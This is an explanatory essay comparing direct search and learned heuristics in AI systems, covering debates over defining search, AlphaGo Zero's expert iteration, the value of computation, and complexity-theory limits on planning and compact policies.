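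Lucius Bushnaq, who also works on the theory of neural networks, was unimpressed by this. If changing a network's parameters in half of the possible directions makes no difference, the network already has a great deal of freedom, and those directions need not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. Vendrov's figure is also no longer a good guide to how many parameters such abilities need. In 2023 Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although Meta trained it on more text and did not make it by shrinking GPT-3.

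Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that a preference for weights with a small norm, which Vendrov accepts, is nearly equivalent to a preference for short descriptions. Vendrov said this would be a crux for him. But Bushnaq only summarised the mathematics, and he wasn't sure that its complexity measure was description length.

The compression argument predicts search because search algorithms are short, so it fails if training doesn't reward brevity. Heuristic generators give a different reason to expect search. Search guided by good heuristics may perform well enough to justify its computation, and gradient descent does reward performance. Vendrov's trade-off still applies, since a generator also uses up part of the network, but it is no longer obvious that a network of fixed size does better without one.

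### How much of the dispute is about a word

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define search differently. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth said that he counts a process as search if it takes in an objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. Vendrov looks at how many candidates the process evaluates. Both call A* a search, but they differ on a human who solves a hard problem mostly by thinking about abstractions and analogies. Wentworth considers this a more advanced search, while Vendrov guesses that such a person evaluates a few dozen possibilities at most and calls the process "not very search-like".

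Vendrov also objected that Wentworth's definition includes Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves systems of linear equations directly, without trying candidates. Another commenter thought it even included lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that handle only a small number of problems. That rules out small tables but leaves the boundary vague.

We can make the difference more precise by asking where the selection happens. *Searching for Search* measures selection in bits, where picking one solution out of 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of optimisation. Suppose a chess player has about a million (2²⁰) possible lines of play. Her concepts of what matters in the position narrow these to 8, and she compares those to pick one. Her concepts supplied 17 of the 20 bits, and the comparison supplied the other 3. The post cites the finding that master players remember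 real positions far better than novices, but lose the advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their concepts fit the positions that occur in actual games, but not most others.

Vendrov would say that this player barely searches and Wentworth would say that she searches well, but that is only a disagreement about the word "search". The substantive question is whether the 17 bits came from training or from run-time computation. If she learned her concepts over thousands of games, most of the bits came from training, and she would be nearly helpless in a new game. If she can look at the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out useful concepts on the spot, the bits came from run-time computation, even though she compares only 8 candidates at the end. Wentworth's argument depends on the player being of this second kind.

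Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search doesn't separate direct optimisation from learned heuristics, because it covers only inputs and outputs. A language model that learned to turn almost any request into a decent plan would qualify, even if it never compared two options. So the usefulness of systems that accept many goals is not in itself evidence for direct optimisation. The evidence has to come from the mechanisms he describes, such as A* and relaxation, which do evaluate candidates or parts of them.

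*Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) doubts that search can be usefully defined. Hudson compares babble and prune, which generates options and then filters them, with gradient descent, which keeps adjusting a single option, and binary search, which starts with all the options and halves them at each step. A definition wide enough for all three says roughly that a process keeps revising sets of options until it settles on an action, which Hudson calls useless as a guide to finding search inside a neural network. It is also unclear how simple a process can be and still count as search, since one could describe a thermostat as searching over "up" and "down". And because a network can take only a limited number of steps in each pass, it has to approximate any open-ended search with a series of heuristics. Hudson suggests looking for individual steps instead, such as evaluating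 or eliminating an option.

These difficulties are serious for anyone trying to find search by inspecting a network's weights, but they matter less to whether search can compete. A researcher can let a program evaluate more candidates and see whether its performance improves, without deciding how to classify borderline cases such as thermostats.

### Cheaper computation

People who expect search to win can also point to the history of AI. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes it attractive to build in what they know, but much more later becomes available.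 Sutton's chess example favours search, because the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.

But *The Bitter Lesson* names two methods that scale in this way, "search and learning", and in Sutton's history both beat rules that people wrote by hand. A network that learns its heuristics from millions of games is an example of learning, so the essay supports learned heuristics as well as search.

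Cheaper computation helps search when the heuristic's outputs are worse than search's. If they are equally good, a lower price doesn't change the number of decisions needed for training to recover its cost, about 100,000 in the earlier worked example, because training and search become cheaper by the same factor. But suppose each of the heuristic's outputs does damage worth as much as 5,000 units of computation, which raises the threshold to about 200,000 decisions. If the price of computation halves, the same damage is worth 10,000 units, more than the 9,999 that the heuristic saves, and training never recovers its cost. As computation gets cheaper, mistakes become relatively more expensive, so it makes sense to search harder to avoid them. A developer could also spend the savings on more training, which would reduce the damage. Which use is better depends on the problem, and Sutton's essay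 doesn't compare them.

### Whether planning would take over

The most ambitious version of the case for search predicts that a system will start with learned heuristics and later replace them with search. The commenter on *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* who raised self-improvement attributed this view to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and said they expect the change to be sudden.

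In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis describes how a network might gradually move from learned reflexes to general-purpose search. The example is a network trained on platform games. At first it has only reflexes, such as jumping when something flies towards it. Then the designers vary the height of the jump from level to level, and the network learns to test the height and adjust. Next they let abilities combine, so that in some levels jumping also fires a shot, which could break a fragile vase nearby. If a level can have or lack each of 20 features, there are about a million combinations, too many for the network to learn a response to each. It now has to work out a response for itself, which requires some internal standard of what counts as doing well.

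Trying out responses in the game is risky, so a network that can predict their results has an advantage. Once its model is good enough for prediction, the network can also use it to plan. At this stage, its old reflexes still determine most of its behaviour. But planning takes the network into unfamiliar situations where there is more to gain, and where planning works but the reflexes fail. Training therefore gives planning more influence, which leads to still more unfamiliar situations. Ruthenis expects planning to dominate eventually.

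Ruthenis calls the story highly speculative and its details probably very wrong, and no experiment in the post supports it. The story's weakest step is assuming that planning works in unfamiliar places. The planner depends on a model the network learned in familiar places. If that model is wrong in unfamiliar ones, the plans will fail along with the reflexes, and training would then teach the network to stay where its reflexes work.

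Even if the feedback loop runs as described, the system still has heuristics. Much of the work of Ruthenis's planner is rewriting old heuristics and training new ones, and the post describes agency itself as a collection of heuristics for producing better heuristics. A walking robot with such a planner might work out a new gait the first time it encountered ice, but it would then have to practise the gait until it could use it without planning each step.

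## The case for combining the two

Heuristics can cut the computation a search needs, and the results of searches make good training data for heuristics. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge observes that programs which plan almost always combine the two methods. Typically, a learned policy gives the planner a good starting point and a learned value function lets it stop early. Millidge expects advanced AI to be mostly amortised because running a trained function takes much less computation and humans seem to work that way too. Others who expect a hybrid think the planner will be in charge.

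### How a network guides a search

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The program then estimates how good that position is and updates the average score of every move along the path. In the plain version, the estimate comes from playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. One random game is weak evidence about a position, so the program needs a large number of them.

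In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that replaces the random games with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

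score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that went through this move, and starts at 0. P is the network's probability for the move. "Total visits" is the number of earlier simulations that went through any move from this position, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. This term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high P and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus and slightly raises the others, so Q matters most in the long run.

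In this example, a position has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. c is set to 1, and evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The evaluations in the last column are made up, but the scores follow from the formula.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
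| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |

Before the first visit, all three scores are 0, and the example breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the highest P. A's value is −0.2, so its score on the second visit is −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, and the simulation follows B. The third visit goes through B to one of the opponent's replies. The position after that reply is worth only 0.2 to the first player, so B's average drops from 0.4 to 0.3, but this is still high enough for the fourth visit to go to B.

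If the search stopped here, the program would play B, the move with the most visits, although the network had given A twice B's probability. C has had no visits. If the averages for A and B stayed at −0.2 and 0.3, the search would first try C on its eighteenth visit.

The policy narrows the search. In Go, if it concentrates the search on five moves at each step, looking four moves ahead means scoring 625 positions instead of 3.9 billion. The value estimate shortens the search, because the program can evaluate a position a few moves ahead instead of playing on to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero used only 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

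*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) measured how much a policy network helps tree search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. With 10,000 simulations per move, a search guided by the network won 97% of its games against a plain search. The network halved the search's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. At this level of play, then, using the network improved results much more than spending the same time on extra search.

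The drawback is that the search can repeat the network's mistakes. If the network gives the best move a probability close to zero, the search may never visit it. During training, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position so that the search might try any move. Anthony and colleagues kept an ordinary exploration term in their formula, which guarantees at least one visit to every move available at the current position. Neither measure guarantees that the search will look far enough beyond a move that seems unpromising to find out why it is good.

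### Training the network on the search

The network also learns from the search. Anthony and colleagues call their method expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. It repeats four steps:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. In each position, a search guided by the network looks for a better move than the network would pick alone.
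3. Training adjusts the network so that a single evaluation comes closer to the search's result.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Each search examines a single position, but the network learns a heuristic from the results of earlier searches and applies it to positions that no search has examined.

Silver and colleagues developed the same method independently for AlphaGo Zero. Apart from a penalty on large weights, their training minimises

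(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is +1 if the current player went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's prediction of z. The sum runs over the moves a, with p(a) the network's probability for move a and π(a) the search's. In the simplest case, π(a) is the move's share of the visits. In the three-move example the shares are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so training raises the network's probability for B and lowers the other two. The next search of a similar position will start with B and can use its visits to look further ahead.

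An experiment in Hex shows how much search one network evaluation can replace. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, using 400,000 positions the search had analysed. Playing without search, the network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. The training data took one search per position, so if we ignore the computation used to fit the network, it saves computation overall after about 400,000 moves.

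The training target also affects how strong the network becomes. One version learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. Moves that are almost equally good receive similar shares of visits, so training on those shares penalises the network less for confusing two such moves than for choosing a blunder.

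A network that imitates a fixed search can't be expected to get much better than that search. If the search improves along with the network, that limit rises. In Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments, later networks without search comfortably beat earlier networks with search. Starting from the same network, expert iteration also produced stronger policies faster than REINFORCE, a method that learns from wins and losses without looking ahead.

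The finished program, which combined a network with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It could not be tested against the newer MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

Expert iteration makes it hard to say whether such a system's ability comes from search or from learning. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, running about 1,600 simulations per move. Even at 100 moves per game, that comes to about 780 billion simulations, whereas the updates to the network's weights processed 1.4 billion positions. Search therefore used nearly all of the training computation. With search switched off, the finished program would be a purely amortised player, but its heuristics would still have come from an enormous amount of direct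 optimisation.

The loop depends on the search finding better outputs than the network does. In Go, the search has exact rules and every finished game has a definite winner. With a faulty world model, the search might choose a worse move than the network would, and training on that move would make the network worse. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero's designers replaced the best network so far only if a new one beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games. Anthony and colleagues found such tests unnecessary in Hex. The tests are quick in a board game, but a company comparing two ways of planning factories couldn't build 400 factories to test them.

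A commenter on Millidge's post described a similar loop for language models, in which a developer samples many answers to each question, keeps those that a reward model scores highly, and trains the language model on them. The "search" is just a choice among finished answers, and the training can only be as good as the reward model's scores.

### When a search is worth its computation

During its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move, however obvious the move was. A system with limited computation needs a way to decide when to search and when to stop. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed in 1968 that a system could choose its computations by how much they were expected to improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a working method for game programs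 in the late 1980s.

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a penalty for performing it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes choosing computations as a decision process in which the states are the system's beliefs and the actions are computations. The system keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

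Suppose the best known action is worth 10. A rival action has an uncertain value, normally distributed with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. Without further thought, the system should take the known action. If it could learn the rival's value exactly, it would switch whenever that value turned out to be above 10. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit of a computation in this situation as

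benefit = ∫ p(x) (x − 10) dx, for x from 10 to infinity

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's estimated value after the computation. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and with d the gap between the two actions in standard deviations, the integral equals

σ [φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Here d = (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5, so the benefit is 2 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.40. The rival has a 31% chance of being better than the known action, and when it is better, it is better by about 1.28 on average. If it turns out to be worse, the system keeps the known action and loses only what it spent on thinking. It should therefore deliberate only if finding out costs less than 0.40.

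The benefit depends heavily on the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.5, learning the rival's value is worth only 0.004, because the rival is very unlikely to be the better choice. With a standard deviation of 4, it is worth 1.15. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) points out that information has no value if it cannot change the decision, and constructs cases in which choosing the most informative computation captures only a tiny fraction of the available benefit.

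Russell tested this approach in Othello, a board game with relatively few moves per position. The program repeatedly analysed the continuation with the highest expected net benefit and stopped when no continuation had a positive one. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about 76,000 positions to the other program's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, but it is still impressive that the program played at least as well in them with about a sixtieth of the positions. It also relied on experience, because its probability distributions came from statistics that Russell and Wefald had gathered on Othello positions.

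To keep the calculation manageable, such programs usually assume that each computation will be the last one before the system acts. But several computations may be worthwhile together even when the first is not worthwhile alone. Suppose the rival's value in the example depends on 16 independent unknowns, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each computation reveals one of them but lowers the value of the final outcome by 0.01. The first computation has a benefit of only 0.004, so a system that looks one step ahead stops immediately. All 16 together would have a benefit of 0.40 and lower the outcome's value by 0.16.

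Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, even though their Othello program did well with it. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for more computation, the optimal rule does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the optimal rule's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. At a cost of 0.01 per computation, that limits the system in the example to about 40 computations on average.

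Tuisov notes that working out the best allocation of computation is generally as difficult as the original search. It can even be harder. A practical system therefore needs a rule for deciding when to search that takes little computation itself, such as "search longer if the two best moves have similar scores". That rule is a heuristic, and the system can learn it. Even a system that relies heavily on search must make some decisions without searching, because if every decision required a search, including the decision to search, it could never start.

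The usual versions of Monte Carlo tree search lack even an easily computed rule of this kind. Hay and colleagues explain that they borrow their selection rule from bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants every pull to pay well, so bandit methods avoid options that currently look poor, and they include no rule for when to stop. In tree search, only the final choice of move counts, so a program can usefully simulate moves that look bad if the results might change that choice.

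### Which part leads

A commenter on Millidge's post contrasted two kinds of hybrid. In one, a language model controls the system and calls other programs when needed. In the other, a planner controls the system and uses a neural network to suggest a few abstract steps and predict their results. The planner first chooses a strategy, then works out the tactics for its first stage, then individual actions. The commenter expected AI companies to build the first kind because it was easy to add tools to an existing language model, and thought that military developers might prefer the second because they value reliability. That last guess seems doubtful, since a planner whose options and predictions all come from a neural network can't be more reliable than the network.

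AlphaGo Zero combines direct optimisation with learned heuristics. Its search selects every move, using a network that supplies every candidate's probability and nearly every evaluation. Each would be much weaker without the other, so how to divide a fixed amount of computation between them is a more useful question than which contributes more. Replying in the comments, a person who appears to be Millidge says that nobody has a good model of this yet, but lists conditions that favour planning: discrete actions, known and fairly predictable consequences, and the ability to recognise a bad line of play before following it to the end.

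The value of computation gives at least a partial answer. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions like the one in the example, and each search that reveals the rival's value uses compute worth 0.1. In 99 of the decisions the situation is familiar and the standard deviation is 0.5, while in the other it is 4. Searching every time uses compute worth 10 for a total benefit of about 1.6. Searching only in the unfamiliar case uses compute worth 0.1 for a benefit of 1.15. A system that searches only in that case is mostly amortised, as Millidge expects, but only because of how much compute a search uses. If each search used compute worth less than 0.004, the system should search every time.

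Chris Leong, who raised self-improvement in a comment on *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, ended the discussion with DragonGod on a similar division of labour, in which heuristics handle routine decisions and explicit thought is used for new situations and for revising the heuristics. Explicit thought suits new situations, such as the one unfamiliar decision in a hundred, because they involve more uncertainty.

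Explicit thought can also be used to revise heuristics, a benefit that the calculation for a single decision leaves out. In the original example, improving one decision by 0.40 does not justify spending 5 on a search. But if the search leads to a better heuristic that the system will use 10,000 times, an improvement of just 0.001 each time adds up to 10. A system that learns from its searches should therefore search more than one that discards the results, even if it then makes nearly all its decisions by heuristic.

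## Whether the cost of search is a law of computation

DragonGod's suggestion that better algorithms cannot make direct optimisation viable in rich environments is a claim about computational complexity. Theorems proved since the 1980s rule out efficient planners for several broad kinds of problem, but some of them also rule out efficient heuristics for the same problems.

### Complexity classes

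A complexity class groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. Each of these four classes contains the one before it:

- **P**: some algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³.
- **NP**: some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is easy to check that a map coloured with three colours has no two neighbouring regions of the same colour, but finding such a colouring can be hard.
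- **PSPACE**: some algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME**: some algorithm solves the problem in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXPTIME-complete problem. Most researchers believe that NP and PSPACE are also larger than P, but nobody has proved it. No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem correctly, even with unlimited time.

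### Chess on a growing board

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether White can force a win in generalised chess, which allows boards of any size (*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*, 2022). This means no program can solve the problem in polynomial time, whether it searches or not.

The theorem describes what happens as the board grows. Ordinary chess has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move for each position. Nobody could build the table because there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, but that follows from the size of ordinary chess, not from the theorem. The real world is also a single environment, so a theorem about growth cannot by itself show that planning in it is infeasible.

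A huge number of possible moves doesn't make a game hard either. Fraenkel uses nim as an example. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim positions of moderate size allow more moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101, only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, and the player can then win whatever the opponent does.

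A nim player who knows this rule doesn't have to search the game's enormous tree. Chess seems to have no such rule. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* accepts that heuristics may capture much of chess, but takes the EXPTIME result as evidence that a large core of tactics can never be analysed simply. If so, that core is hard for heuristics as well as for search.

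### Hidden information

The standard model for planning in general is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and the chosen action. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares versions of this model that differ in what the planner can observe.

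If the planner can always observe the state, it can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, in time polynomial in the number of states. But a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that when the description of the system is very compact, no algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of that description.

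If the planner sees only part of the state, finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The right action can depend on everything the planner has observed so far. With 10 possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, and the best policy may choose different actions after many of them. If the planner observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan is then a fixed list of actions.

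Planning under hidden information becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. This is usually less restrictive than it sounds, because many agents discount the future, counting each step's reward slightly less than the previous one's. If each reward counts for 90% of the one before, a reward 100 steps away has less than a thirty-thousandth of its original weight. The agent can ignore everything beyond some point and still compute an approximate answer, though possibly very slowly.

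These results support DragonGod's claim that total optimisation is infeasible, at least if it means finding the best output every time. They don't apply to a planner that only has to find a good output.

### Planning by sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for finding a nearly optimal action in environments with any number of states, even infinitely many. The planner can see the current state, but it needs no table of probabilities, only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. For each decision, it does the following:

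1. From the current state, it tries each of the k available actions C times in the simulator.
2. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C sampled outcomes, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
4. It takes the best action at the top.

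The running time is proportional to (kC)ᴴ, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner only has to estimate the average value of what might happen next, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. So chance and a vast number of states, two features of rich environments, do not in themselves make planning infeasible.

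The main difficulty is the horizon H. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total reward is then at most 10, and ignoring everything after step H changes the estimate by at most 0.9ᴴ × 10, which falls below 1 when H is 22. With two actions and three samples of each at every state, a tree of that depth has 6²² leaves, or about 130 quadrillion. Three samples are also too few to guarantee a good decision. To ensure that the planner's total reward is within 1 of the best possible, the proof uses a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at every state. The running time is then on the order of 10⁸⁷², which is infeasible on any computer.

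Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the running time. Sampling less at deeper levels can bring it down to roughly its square root. If only a few states are reachable, merging repeated states stops the tree from growing exponentially. The planner can also use an existing estimate of the value function at the bottom of the tree, where the basic algorithm puts zeros. Suppose a learned value function in the example is never wrong by more than 2. Its error changes the estimate at the top by at most 0.9ᴴ × 2, which falls below 1 after seven steps. With three samples per action, the tree then has about 280,000 branches at the bottom. A fairly crude heuristic has shortened the search by 15 steps, although the number of branches still grows exponentially with depth.

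Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at every point and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing on the way down indicates where the reward is, so a planner has to try a large share of the leaves, of which there are about 1.1 trillion at a depth of 40. As in Vendrov's randomly generated mazes, a learned heuristic would do no better unless the same tree kept coming up.

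### How much better algorithms help

Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for skipping irrelevant lines in two-player games, is a good test of DragonGod's claim because it improves search without any learning. Suppose a chess program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then examines a second move and finds that one reply leaves it in a lost position. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first.

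Pruning works best when the program examines the best moves first. With b legal moves in each position and a depth of n moves, the Chessprogramming wiki gives the smallest number of final positions as

b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round n/2 up and down. For 35 legal moves and a depth of four, this is 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449, compared with 1,500,625 without pruning. The benefit grows with depth:

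| Moves ahead | Without pruning | With perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

At eight moves, pruning reduces the work by a factor of about 750,000. The work still grows exponentially, but pruning halves the exponent, so each additional pair of moves multiplies the work by 35 instead of 1,225.

Move-ordering heuristics, such as trying captures first, can be very good. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the ordering in real chess programs as almost perfect.

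Better algorithms therefore help greatly, even if the cost of search still grows in the same general way. Problem relaxation, the method Wentworth recommends for generating heuristics, can also save a lot of work, though on some problems it saves none. DragonGod's claim counts against search in practice only if the remaining growth matters at the depth to which a system needs to plan.

### The same limits on heuristics

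A proof that planning is hard might not limit learned heuristics. Any map that can be coloured with three colours has a short solution, a list of the regions and their colours, though finding it may take an extremely long time. Similarly, a decision problem where planning is hard might have a compact, near-perfect policy. Training could use a vast amount of computation once to find that policy, and the trained system would then need little computation at run time. Learned heuristics would have a decisive advantage on such problems.

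In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) constructed a family of decision problems that have short descriptions but, under a standard assumption, no compact policy that comes near the optimum.

The states in these problems are strings of bits. Each bit's next value depends on only a few of the current bits and the action, so the rules take little space to write down even though the number of states is exponential. The policy sees the whole state, and the reward depends on one bit. Allender and colleagues define a compact policy as any Boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations) whose size is polynomial in the length of the problem's description. That definition covers neural networks, decision trees and almost any other form a learned heuristic might take.

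The proof relies on a game between a verifier with limited computing power and a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true, for example that a position is a forced win. The verifier asks random questions and checks whether the answers are consistent. Earlier work had shown that every problem in PSPACE has such a game, in which a good prover can convince the verifier of true claims but no prover has much chance of convincing it of false ones.

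Allender and colleagues turned this game into a decision problem. The state is the contents of the verifier's memory, the actions are the prover's answers, and the system receives a reward if the verifier accepts the claim. The best policy is therefore to answer as the unlimited prover would. If a compact policy did nearly as well, anyone could solve a PSPACE problem with a small circuit by connecting the policy to the verifier, running the game several times and checking whether the verifier ever accepted. The theorem assumes that small circuits can't solve every problem in PSPACE, even with a different circuit for each input size, and most computer scientists believe this.

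For infinitely many problems in the family, every compact policy misses not only the exact optimum but also any approximation of the best expected reward within a polynomial factor chosen in advance. Designers can also construct the problems so that these policies do badly in a non-negligible share of the states, rather than only in a few rare ones.

In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had reached a related conclusion for problems with hidden information. They showed that an efficient system most likely can't carry out the best policy at run time "even if an arbitrary amount of precomputation is allowed". Training is a form of precomputation, so under their assumptions no amount of training would enable an efficient system to carry out that policy.

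These limits also apply to fast planners, because a circuit of polynomial size can reproduce any planner that runs in polynomial time. They don't apply to slow ones. A planner that tries every possibility could find the best action in Allender and colleagues' problems using a modest amount of memory but exponential time. As Kearns and colleagues observe of their own algorithm, a simulator plus a search procedure may be a very compact description of a policy. On this family of problems, then, a system with enough time would do better by searching than by running any heuristic of feasible size. This is roughly the opposite of what the intractability argument suggests, but the time required makes it of little practical use to anyone building a planner.

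Training has a theoretical advantage when a good policy exists in a limited class, such as policies that compute a weighted sum of the current measurements. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns and colleagues showed that the amount of simulation needed to choose a nearly best policy from such a class under hidden information depends on how complicated the class is, not on the number of states. If small changes to a policy's parameters change its behaviour smoothly, gradient descent can also improve it. The time for each gradient step grows only linearly with the horizon, while a sampled search tree grows exponentially.

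Linear rather than exponential growth is a large improvement, and it supports the view that learned heuristics suit long horizons. But the guarantee concerns the best policy in the policy class, which may still be bad, and gradient descent may stop before reaching it. Finding the best small policy is also hard in general. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, under hidden information, this problem is complete for a complexity class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. An efficient method that always found the best small policy would therefore imply that P equals NP, contrary to common belief.

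### Gwern's argument

These results all describe the hardest problems of each kind. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that they show very little about what an intelligent system can achieve. It responds to critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam, who had argued that the difficulty of real problems grows so steeply that even very capable AI would gain little from its extra intelligence.

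In Gwern's reconstruction, the critics argue that most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so any system can solve only small instances of them. The best system therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals and gains only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern considers the argument valid but each premise false or questionable. The essay is about AI and humans, but much of it also applies to planners competing with heuristics.

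Its best point is that systems rarely need exact answers to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Even so, researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.0474% of the shortest for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. In planning, a program that Gwern cites translates problems into logical formulas and then looks for values that satisfy them. It solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 989,250 possible actions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice.

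A system can also avoid the hard problem. A warehouse robot that struggles to find its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern's most striking example is the US National Security Agency, which often got round encryption without solving the mathematics, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It intercepted computers in the post to implant hardware, tapped private cables and obtained keys by legal orders. Even if breaking a code by exhaustive search is hopeless, an agent that wants the message can compare other ways of getting it.

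These examples show that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to individual problems, but they are weaker evidence about rich environments because they involve no hidden information. In route planning, all the distances are known, and the satellite problem has known rules and predictable actions. Approximate answers work very well for the travelling salesman problem, but Allender and colleagues proved that for some decision problems no fast method can find even a good approximate answer. Their problems are artificial, since each encodes a mathematical game designed to be difficult, and nobody knows how much of the real world resembles them. So neither the theorems nor Gwern's examples settle how hard it is to plan something like a company's next ten years.

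Gwern also argues that faster hardware and better code can let one system solve problems several times as large as another can. The critics are closer to the truth on this point than Gwern allows, because the claim holds where difficulty grows slowly with problem size, but less so where it grows exponentially. Even with perfect pruning, a chess program given a thousand times as much computation can look only about eleven moves ahead instead of eight.

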